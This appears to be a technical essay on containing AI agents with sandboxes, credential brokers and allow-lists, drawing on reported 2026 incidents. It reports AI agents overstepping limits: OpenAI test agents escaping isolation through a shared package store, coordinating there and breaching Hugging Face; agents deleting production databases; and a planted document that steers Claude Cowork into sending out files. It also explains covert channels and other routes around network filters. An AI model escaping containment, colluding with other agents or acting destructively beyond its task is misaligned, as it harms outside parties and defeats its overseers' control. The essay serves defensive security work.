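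A boundary also has to be in place before anything untrusted runs. Three of the vulnerabilities that outsiders reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 involved code that ran before the user had consented. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes a project's settings.

Virtual machines are usually the strongest of the three, because code that takes over the simulated computer still has to escape it. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms sit outside the simulated kernel and would survive such a takeover. But *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of an August 2026 test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, defeated an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester concluded that such machines have too many points of attack to contain a modern agent with hacking skills. In Anthropic's experience,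 however, the standard components held, and the failures came from software it had written itself.

These reports can't be used to rank sandboxes. Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs and access-control models against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. A safety case that cites a sandbox therefore needs tests of that exact configuration by an attacker at least as capable as the agent inside.

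### The confinement problem

Every practical sandbox shares something with the outside world, such as a disk, a processor or a service that supplies software. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) illustrated the resulting difficulty with a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. He wrote that even if the program never gains unauthorized access, it can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner.

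Lampson called the task of preventing a program from leaking information the confinement problem. His rules address only leaks, so a perfectly confined program could still return badly wrong accounts. He saw no general technical remedy for wrong results short of certifying the program, though they at least leave the customer with evidence, which a leak usually does not.

Lampson's examples of leaks begin with obvious ones, such as a program saving a file where its owner can read it. Others are harder to spot, such as a program encoding a few bits in the bill for its services. The program could also hold a file open or leave it closed, which a second program can detect by trying to open the same file. Or it could alternate between calculating and using the disk, so that a second program notices the change in the computer's performance. He called routes like the last one covert channels, because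 nobody intended them to carry information.

Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity where closing it is impractical. This protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit every ten seconds, a 128-bit token leaks in about 21 minutes, while a one-megabyte customer file takes about two and a half years.

The simplest way to guarantee confinement is "total isolation", in which the program never calls any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. He proposed a weaker rule, that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined itself. A program is trusted if the customer believes it will neither leak the data nor help the confined program leak it. For a program to deserve that trust, its designers have to find every channel through which it could let data leak, and Lampson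 doubted that any rigorous method could do this for a system of even moderate complexity.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI wrongly trusted a shared service that it let agents in isolated containers access. The company was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, and a research model of similar size that it had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software using a specified vulnerability.

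According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in its own container. The network controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, block prohibited destinations, and let staff see and attribute what a model did on the network. OpenAI also intended to isolate the agents from one another.

To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off safeguards on their behavior. The agents ran without the classifiers that stop high-risk hacking in OpenAI's products. They also ran without the products' system prompts, which are standing instructions that encourage a model to stay within bounds, and without "auto-review", in which another model checks risky actions before they take effect.

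The containers still needed ordinary software packages, which OpenAI supplied through an internal copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. Many agents shared one login for it. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. This required no security flaw, because the shared login allowed them to write there. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet through the store. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI observed both the message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

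On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Heavy traffic from agents continued until the store became unavailable on July 4. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, blocked the flaws it had found, started a fresh copy and resumed the tests on July 7.

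By the end of July 8, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again. They searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for material about their test and found login credentials that its users had accidentally made public. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the server components that process datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

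Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. It attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking about its own data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym runs, and on July 20 they connected the runs to the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, 24 days after the June 27 alert.

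OpenAI also invited outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

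Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and this 22% accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the expected answers without breaking into anything, but they believed that an automated scorer would check their records and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI ran no such check, and the answers would have earned full marks.

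OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, an automated analysis assigned this motive to about 60 and the search for solutions or other agents' records to about 30, though the investigators had no time to check the labels closely. If they are right, limiting what the agents knew about the scoring system helped cause the attack, because it gave them a reason to break into another company.

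### The assumptions that failed

The containers in OpenAI's design could reach the internet through the package store, although the design treated a container without a direct connection as cut off. Lampson's rule required the store to be either trustworthy or confined, and it was neither. Separate containers also didn't isolate the agents from each other, because they all had access to the same store. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory's makers did not design it to hide one user's activity from another.

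Two more assumptions concerned the response. The first was that repairing the known flaws would restore the boundary, but agents got through the rebuilt store by other means within about two days. The second was that staff would recognize a serious warning, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not see the importance of the message board. Hiding OpenAI's own passwords would not have prevented the attack either, because the agents found other people's credentials online.

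OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and surrounds them with two separate layers of network isolation. The extra layers matter because, in the test that Schneier quotes, a virtual machine alone was not enough.

### What stood behind the boundary

In this incident, an enforced boundary broke. "These agents cannot reach the internet" is a claim about what the agents can do, and a network rule is the right kind of control to support it. The rule failed because the surrounding software had flaws and offered an indirect route to the internet. The failure did not come from confusing confidentiality controls with behavioral controls, and it can be addressed with stronger isolation and harder tests.

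Evidence of isolation covers what agents can learn and reach while the isolation holds. It does not show that the agents are harmless, which is a question for behavioral controls. OpenAI knew little about how these agents would behave if the boundary failed. It had switched off the behavioral safeguards, and its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than research runs. After the attack, it reviewed old training records and found that the research model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks during part of its training, and that training had sometimes rewarded this.

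The agents' own restraint was weak. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been active on the board for hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined it. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they warn that it may have made the agents look better than they were.

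OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the missing safeguards would have made a large difference. Using the system prompt and software of its commercial products could reduce models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI already knew what to look for when it obtained them. The independent investigation did not assess how effective the safeguards were.

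Better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents, according to researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). A simple calculation shows why a safety case needs both kinds of evidence. Let b be the chance that the boundary fails, and a the chance that agents do harm if it does:

chance of harm outside the sandbox = b × a

A developer with no evidence about behavior has to assume a = 1, and b grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and a message board lets all of them use a gap that one of them finds.

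Researchers can estimate a by testing agents in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) gave Anthropic's models routine tasks in such sandboxes and placed something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached for it in a fifth to a third of cases. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, so these rates don't estimate how often the models do this in normal use. Reaching outside is also not necessarily harmful, and recent models went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones.

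Simple measures reduced the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. With the largest reduction, a model that did so in a third of cases would do so in about 1.3%. One measure is to describe the sandbox and its rules to the model. Another is to give the model a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack appeared to lack such an option. Few of the agents considered alerting a human, and those that did sometimes reasoned that they had no way to do it.

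## Keeping secrets away from the agent

A sandboxed agent usually still needs services outside the sandbox, such as a database or a cloud provider, and most of them require a credential (a password, key or token). Developers can put the credential where the agent can read it, or give it to a broker that uses it for the agent. A broker prevents the agent from copying the credential, but how much it limits the agent's actions depends on the broker's design.

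### A key as information and as power

Many services accept a bearer token, a string that gives access to anyone who presents it. Like a password, the token is both information that a reader can copy and a means of access that works until the service stops accepting it.

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on lending secrets to agents, distinguishes two attacks on a system that relies on an access token. In extraction, the attacker obtains the token or something that works like it. In misuse, the attacker makes the service perform an operation that the user did not authorize. Extraction makes misuse easy, but an attacker who can steer the agent may not need to extract the token.

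Developers usually enable an agent to act by giving it a reusable secret, a practice Yu and colleagues call "authorization by exposure". They cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills (packages of instructions and code that agents load) that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3%.

### One request through three designs

Suppose an employee asks an agent how many invoices are overdue. The invoices are in a database on the company network, and the database requires a token.

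A secret is exposed if the agent can read it, as when a database token sits in a settings file in the agent's environment. The agent reads the file, writes a query and sends it to the database with the token. The database checks the token, runs the query and returns the result. By then the token may also be in the model's context and in the session log. If an attacker uses text to get the agent to send the token elsewhere, the attacker can use it from another computer until someone revokes it.

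With a forwarding broker, the agent sends the same query, without a token, to an address on its own machine. The broker checks that the database is a permitted destination, attaches the token, forwards the query and returns the number. The agent never has the token, but if it sends a command to delete all invoices, the broker attaches the token to that command too.

A named-operation broker lets the agent choose only from a list of operations. For example, when the agent requests "count overdue invoices", the broker writes the query, attaches the token and returns the number. If the list has no delete operation, the broker rejects a request to delete invoices without using the token.

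Both brokers keep the token secret, so both would pass a noninterference test that runs the agent twice with different valid tokens. The forwarding broker would pass even if the agent deleted every invoice in both runs.

Still, the forwarding broker limits the attacker's time. An attacker who copies a token valid for 90 days has up to 90 days to use it. An attacker who can only steer an agent that uses the broker has to act while the agent is running, perhaps for an hour. This limit hinders an attacker who wants to watch the database for months much more than one who wants to delete it, because a deletion can take a single request.

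### A credential proxy in healthcare

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a forwarding broker designed for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. It runs as a "sidecar", a separate container next to the agent's own. The agent sends its language model requests to the sidecar, which adds the key, forwards them to the model's provider and returns the answers. An attacker who takes over the agent gets "the proxy interface, not the raw credentials". The sidecar also limits the destinations, rate and size of requests.

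In March 2026 an audit found 12 keys in one agent's startup file, and credential files that any program on the same machine could read. The company fixed the four most serious findings that day by removing stray copies and tightening file permissions. The paper's abstract presents the sidecars as deployed, but its history of the fleet lists them only for the system the company was moving to. The agents measured in the paper still kept their credentials in protected files, so the results don't show how well the sidecars work.

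Maiti also matches the architecture's four layers against eleven published case studies of agent behavior, most of them failures. In one, an agent disclosed 124 email records to someone with no right to them. Maiti matches the cases to the sandbox, the network rules and the rules in the prompt, but never to the credential proxy. In most of the failures, the agents used access they already had, so nobody needed to steal a key.

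Maiti treats access to the patient database as a separate threat, because an agent that can run queries may return patient records to anyone who phrases the request well. Hiding the database password from the agent would not prevent this. The controls Maiti names are limits on the rows and columns the agent can retrieve, and a record of its queries.

### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program led to misuse its own authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In Hardy's account, users could run Tymshare's compiler but not change it. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which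 was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records.

The user did not steal a password or read anything secret. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", Tymshare and the user, and could not specify which one it was using. The compiler's code for writing output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became dangerous when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

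Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorize its use. Under that system, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no rights over the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't give the compiler one.

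*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment goes through with a valid credential.

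An agent that reaches a database through a forwarding broker can fail in a similar way:

1. An employee asks the agent to read a supplier's email and look up the invoice it mentions.
2. The email contains a sentence saying that the supplier's older invoices are duplicates and that the reader should delete them.
3. The agent treats the sentence as part of its task and sends a delete command to the broker.
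4. The broker confirms that the database is a permitted destination and adds the token.
5. The database finds the token valid and deletes the invoices.

The supplier has no account on the database, and neither the supplier nor the agent sees the token. But the broker lets the agent use the company's authority, and the author of the email can use it through the agent. Surapani and colleagues point out that a valid token proves which program sent a request, but not that the request fits the task.

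Hardy's remedy would attach the authority to the task. If the employee's request gave the agent only a capability to read invoices, the broker would reject the delete command at step 4.

### SUDP and CapSeal

Two designs from April 2026 treat keeping a secret and limiting its use as separate goals. SUDP, the protocol by Yu and colleagues, has seven security properties:

| Property | What it requires | Goal |
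|---|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation traces back to an approval by the user | Limited use |
| Operation binding | An approval covers a specific operation, and nobody can substitute another | Limited use |
| Use boundedness | Use stays within the approved limits, such as an expiry time | Limited use |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | Taking over the agent does not expose the secret | Secrecy |
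| Confidentiality under storage breach | Copying the broker's stored data does not expose the secret | Secrecy |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | Reading the broker's memory during an operation does not expose the secret | Secrecy |
| Rotation forward secrecy | Secrets from one period do not expose those from another | Secrecy |

The three limited-use properties rule out misuse, and confidentiality under requester compromise rules out extracting secrets through the agent. The other three properties protect against attackers who reach the broker's data.

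In SUDP, the agent proposes an operation o, such as "delete invoice 1041", and the broker issues a random value r that works only once. The user reviews the operation on a trusted device, which then signs

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The label is a fixed string that marks the purpose of the signature, and ‖ joins text. If the agent changes the operation to "delete all invoices" after the approval, the fingerprint changes and the broker rejects the signature. The device also releases a key that the broker needs to decrypt the stored secret, so the broker can't use the secret until the user has approved an operation.

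The user can approve a single use or issue a standing grant that allows repeated use until it expires. A standing grant covering any command on the invoice database would give the agent about as much freedom as a forwarding broker does.

Yu and colleagues prove that six of the properties hold, given standard cryptographic assumptions and conditions such as an approval screen that shows the whole operation. Protecting the broker's memory requires special hardware. In their implementation, a request through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct one. They simulated the user's signing device, so the figure leaves out the time a person needs to decide. They left computer-checked proofs and a study of the burden of approvals for future work.

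How much SUDP restricts harmful actions depends on the user. If the user approves a dangerous operation, the broker performs it. Yu and colleagues call the question of which operations an agent proposes "a separate concern".

In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker close to the named-operation design. They list keeping secrets undisclosed and setting fine-grained limits on their use as separate goals. They also aim to stop anyone from replaying a captured request or altering the log unnoticed. They chose narrow operations because a general proxy would still let the agent redirect requests or change their contents.

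An agent using CapSeal first requests permission for a particular kind of action. In one example, the permission covers only POST requests, which send data, to a single path on a single host, with contents in a set format. The broker checks that a request meets these limits before adding the key. For commands on another computer, the broker fixes the computer, the user account and the start of the command, and caps the number of arguments and the size of the output.

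Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that give the agent its secrets directly. When scripted prompts tried to make the agent reveal a web service key, both systems leaked it in every trial, while CapSeal never did. None of the three leaked the keys for remote commands.

Other prompts were designed to make the agent send requests to forbidden addresses or run forbidden commands. None succeeded on any system, including the two without CapSeal's limits, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate had an upper bound of 3.7% for each system. The experiment therefore supports the claim that CapSeal keeps a web service key secret, but provides no evidence that CapSeal's limits on use prevent harm. A useful test of those limits would need attacks that succeed without them.

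CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to a remote command. Jin and colleagues did not build storage for secrets in protected hardware, publish log fingerprints outside the system, or test remote commands on real network hosts.

Existing products also tend to address only one of the two goals. Yu and colleagues rated four secret managers and credential proxies, and none tied the use of a secret to an operation the user had approved. They also rated five protocols for delegating authority to agents. These controlled or recorded approvals to varying degrees, but all left a reusable credential with the agent.

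Even a narrow operation can expose a new secret to the agent in its result. For example, if the broker lets the agent create an access token, the agent receives a token it can copy. Yu and colleagues warn that responses may carry sensitive data or additional authority, and CapSeal removes credentials from responses before the agent sees them.

### When the attacker wants the credential

Secret isolation helps most when an attacker wants the credential itself, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic says that its defenses inside the model rely on the user's intent, and that a classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the user had entered the instructions. It adds that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

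A broker would have prevented this theft as long as the credentials stayed outside the agent's environment. Even if Claude had followed the prompt all 25 times, it would have sent the attacker nothing useful. Anthropic repeated a single prompt, so the result does not show how often other prompts would work. But it is strong evidence that a safety case could not rely on the model to keep those credentials private.

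The exercise did not test misuse. The same email could have contained instructions for Claude to delete files from the company's cloud storage, and a forwarding broker would have authenticated the request. Hiding the user's credentials also doesn't help when the attacker supplies a key, as happened with Claude Cowork.

Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the keychain, the password store of the user's operating system, and they never enter the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine instead gets a separate token for each session, with fewer permissions than the user has. Cancelling this token does not affect the user's credentials.

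Code in the virtual machine might still copy the session token, so this design makes an exposed secret less useful instead of hiding every secret. The keychain is a confidentiality control, while the token's narrow permissions are a behavioral control. Separate tokens also let staff cut off one session at a time, which they can't do with a shared login like the one OpenAI's test agents used.

### Two deleted databases

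On February 26, 2026, Claude Code deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, using access it already had. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using the agent to move another website to Amazon's cloud, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a "state file" of the resources it manages. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

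Grigorev had recently changed laptops, and the state file, Terraform's record of existing resources, was still on the old one. Terraform therefore began to create duplicates. He stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. While Claude was working, he copied the old state file to the new laptop. Claude unpacked it, replacing the current file, and then ran "terraform destroy", which removes everything listed in the state file. That now included the course platform's servers, its network and a database with two and a half years of student work. The automatic backups disappeared too, and Amazon needed 24 hours to restore the data from a copy Grigorev could not see.

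Hiding the Amazon credentials from the agent would almost certainly not have prevented the deletion. Terraform uses them to authenticate its requests, and a broker that held the credentials and forwarded those requests would have authenticated the same deletions. Nobody stole or leaked a credential. If anything, the software had too little information. Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a setup mistake that caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete.

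Grigorev's repairs fit this explanation. He turned on deletion protection in Terraform and at Amazon, created backups that Terraform does not control, and began testing them daily. Claude no longer runs Terraform commands, and Grigorev carries out every destructive action himself. None of these measures hides a credential. He also moved the state file to shared storage, which makes information easier for Terraform to find.

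A named-operation broker could have stopped the deletion, but only if its list of operations was specific enough. With the right state file, "terraform destroy" might have done what Grigorev wanted. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the same deletion can be legitimate or a violation, depending on who asked for it and why. It therefore treats "data isolation", which concerns where information may flow, separately from "action alignment", which concerns whether an action serves the task. To protect the course platform, the broker would have had to check both the command's name and the resources it was about to remove.

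In another case two months later, hiding a credential would have helped. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume in nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realizing that it could also delete data.

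If the token had been out of the agent's reach, the agent could not have deleted the database this way. But a broker that forwarded every request to Railway, the hosting company, with the token attached would have let the deletion through, because Railway did not limit its tokens to particular operations. A broker offering only "add domain" and "remove domain" would have blocked it. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reports that the company recovered the data and now delays every deletion through this interface by 48 hours. The delay leaves time to undo a mistake whether the agent found the token or already had it.

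## Allow-lists for destinations, tools and commands

An allow-list of network destinations limits where data can go and what can come in. An allow-list of tools or commands limits the kinds of action the agent can take. A broker that offers only "add domain" and "remove domain" applies a small list of this kind. Developers also list permitted arguments to limit the action itself, for example by letting the agent publish code to only one place.

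### One code-hosting site, many actions

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in projects called repositories, discuss problems and propose changes. Coding agents need it so often that it appears in vendors' standard examples. Cloudflare (2026) uses GitHub and a package registry as examples of allowed hosts for its sandbox, which blocks all other hosts. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to network settings for Codex, offers a preset list of about 70 domains that includes GitHub and several competing sites.

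Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a billing program stored on GitHub. The agent should work on a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect customers until someone merges it into the main version. The table compares three allow-lists the company could use. The last two columns assume that the agent can reach GitHub only through the listed tools.

| Action on GitHub | Destination list: github.com | Tool list: "read file" and "push code" | Argument list: same tools, pushes only to one branch of the company's repository |
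|---|---|---|---|
| Read the billing code | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Push a repair to the branch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Push code with a new flaw to the branch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Push straight to the main version | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Push the billing code to a stranger's repository | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Post customer data in a public comment | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
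| Delete the repository | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

GitHub also checks credentials, so it would not let an account without delete permission delete a repository. But the destination list treats all seven actions alike.

Allowing a site such as GitHub also lets in text that anyone can write. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks Codex to fix a problem described on GitHub, and the description contains hidden instructions to send the latest code change to an outside server. A destination list would block that server, but an attacker could instead tell the agent to post the code on GitHub. *Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) demonstrated a leak through GitHub from NVIDIA's NemoClaw sandbox, which permitted the site by default and "behaved exactly as configured". NVIDIA replied that such scenarios fell outside the scope of its vulnerability reporting program.

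### Files that left through an approved address

Claude Cowork cannot work without contacting api.anthropic.com, the address through which software uses Anthropic's models. Anthropic therefore put it on the product's allow-list. The same address accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could exploit this. The demonstration in PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* ran as follows:

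1. A user gives Cowork a folder of confidential real estate files, then uploads a document that contains hidden instructions and the attacker's key to an Anthropic account.
2. Claude follows the instructions and sends a loan estimate to Anthropic's address, using the attacker's key.
3. The network filter finds the address on its list and lets the request through.
4. Anthropic's server stores the file in the attacker's account.

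Cowork did not ask the user for approval at any point. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration, but customer records also leaked in a separate test with Claude Opus 4.5.

A request has at least a destination, an operation, contents and an account it acts for. Cowork's filter checked the destination but not the account. Outsiders could therefore obtain the user's files even though the claim "Cowork sends data only to approved addresses" stayed true throughout the attack.

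The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same route in Anthropic's chat product in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic first closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability, then told him after he published that it was in scope. Anthropic's first response is partly right, because a model that ignored the hidden instructions would not have sent the file. But developers add a network filter for cases where the model follows such instructions.

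The case led Anthropic to treat allow-list entries as granting capabilities instead of just filtering destinations, since approving its own address had also approved uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that intercepts traffic to that address and passes only requests carrying the session token of Cowork's own virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

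Anthropic placed the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell a Cowork request from any other customer's request. Because the proxy shares the virtual machine with the code it restrains, a safety case that relies on the fix also needs evidence that this code cannot disable or bypass the proxy.

### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

An approved server can also pass data to a server that is not on the list. On October 12, 2026, the security startup AIR reported such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running code in isolation. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an agent could exploit the way servers check digital certificates to make an approved server contact an attacker's server and carry data to it. The sandbox's filter had nothing to block because the sandbox itself never connected to the attacker's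 server.

AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but could not rule it out. Niv Hoffman, AIR's technology chief, told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it did not yet know how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The agents in the OpenAI incident also got out through an approved service, a package store that GitLab (2026) describes as the only entry on the sandbox's allow-list. Data can reach every approved server, every server that an agent can get an approved server to contact, and any server that those can contact in turn. A developer can read the list of approved servers in a settings file, but the servers they can be made to contact depend on software that other organizations run. Lampson's rule for programs also applies to approved servers, so each one has to be either trustworthy or confined.

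A second limit of Vercel's filter is that, for most approved domains, it reads the hostname at the start of an encrypted connection and never decrypts the request. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* warns that the list therefore doesn't determine which application behind the server handles the request. Where this matters, Vercel recommends approving narrow hostnames that serve a single purpose.

### Tools, commands and arguments

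Tool lists are easiest to assess when each tool does one thing. In Claude Code, a user can approve only the tools from a GitHub connection whose names begin with "get_". This approves tools that read but not tools that post, provided the tools' developer named them accurately. Codex also relies on developers' labels. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that calls to a connected tool always need approval if the tool is labeled destructive, so the rule might not cover a tool that deletes data but lacks that label.

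Commands are harder to list because many can run other programs. In Claude Code, the rule "git log *" covers commands that display a project's history, while "git *" covers every git command, including those that publish code. Approving Python permits anything a Python program can do within the sandbox. According to a UT Austin lecture on agent permissions, tool rules govern the agent's calls but not the processes those calls start. Familiar commands can also have unexpected uses. *Claude Code*, a 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, showed that some commands on Claude Code's built-in approved list could leak data.

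An allow rule in Claude Code lets matching commands run without approval. In the ordinary manual mode, the user can still approve other commands when the agent requests them, so the rules alone do not support the claim "the agent runs only listed commands". To support that claim, the agent must also run in a mode that refuses unlisted commands instead of asking the user to approve them.

Argument limits can describe a permitted action most precisely, but Anthropic calls patterns that try to enforce them in command text "fragile". In one of its examples, a rule meant to restrict a download command to GitHub addresses does not match if the agent puts an option before the address or uses a link that redirects to GitHub. Such a mismatch causes an unnecessary prompt if the rule is meant to allow commands, but can let a forbidden command through if the rule is meant to block them.

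Software that parses a request can enforce limits on its arguments more reliably. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a proxy examines each exchange with GitHub. Anthropic says the proxy checks, for example, that the agent pushes only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real credential. Codex offers a coarser limit, which lets users restrict it to three request methods meant for retrieving information. This stops the agent from posting to an approved site in the usual way, but the agent can still send data there in the addresses it requests.

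### Evidence and the claims it supports

Developers can check what a list contains, test whether the system enforces it, and take an inventory of what the approved entries allow.

| Evidence | Destination list | Tool, command or argument list | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration check | Which domains the settings approve, and what happens to the rest | Which tools, commands and values the settings approve | "The company has approved only these entries" |
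| Enforcement test | Attempts to contact other servers | Attempts to use other tools, or the same tools with forbidden values | "The routes we tested are closed" |
| Inventory of functions | Everything the approved servers accept, for any account, and where they can send data | Everything the approved tools can do with the permitted values | "No approved entry allows this harmful action" |

To check a configuration, a reviewer must know how the software interprets its settings. In Vercel Sandbox, a policy with no approved destinations blocks all traffic. But Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, an article for Vercel, mentions empty allow-lists that let traffic through as one way containment can fail. Vercel's own rules can also mislead a reviewer. For example, if a developer writes a rule that attaches a credential to requests for one path on a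 site, requests for other paths still go through, without the credential, unless the developer adds a final rule to reject them.

A vendor's description cannot replace an enforcement test. Amazon's cloud division originally described a sandbox mode for agents' code as "complete isolation with no external access", but Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the isolation was incomplete. Tests also have to cover the right programs. GitHub warns that the firewall for its coding agent, Copilot, applies only to processes the agent starts, so blocking the agent's commands does not show that other programs on the machine face the same limits.

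If a tester tries n forbidden requests at random and all of them fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate for such requests is about 3/n, or 1% after 300 failures. But an agent trying to escape will not choose its requests at random, and it may need only one gap, so tests by skilled attackers are more informative. In August 2026, Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to researchers who could escape its sandbox. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape* that the program covered the network firewall. AIR published its finding less than two months later.

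A configuration check and an enforcement test would both have missed the Cowork problem, because Anthropic's address belonged on the list and the filter enforced the list correctly. An inventory of the address's functions would have included file uploads, and a reviewer could then have asked which accounts might receive the files. PromptArmor advises companies to assess domains for such risks before approving them. GitHub's inventory is long and can change whenever the site adds a feature. The inventory is much shorter for an agent with two tools and one permitted branch, so it is easier to show in a safety case that the agent cannot delete the repository.

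### The cost in usefulness

Cutting off network access would close most of these routes, and Codex does this by default for cloud tasks after setup. Tuttle argues that many jobs are impractical without any network access, since an agent may need to download code, install packages or query a database. Developers can make this less of a problem by changing the allow-list during a job. For example, they can let trusted setup software install packages, then remove network access before the agent runs untrusted code.

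Narrow lists also take work to write. OpenAI says that finding the right domains may take "some trial and error" and offers a ready-made list to simplify the task. A user who chooses that list approves dozens of sites, each with its own functions.

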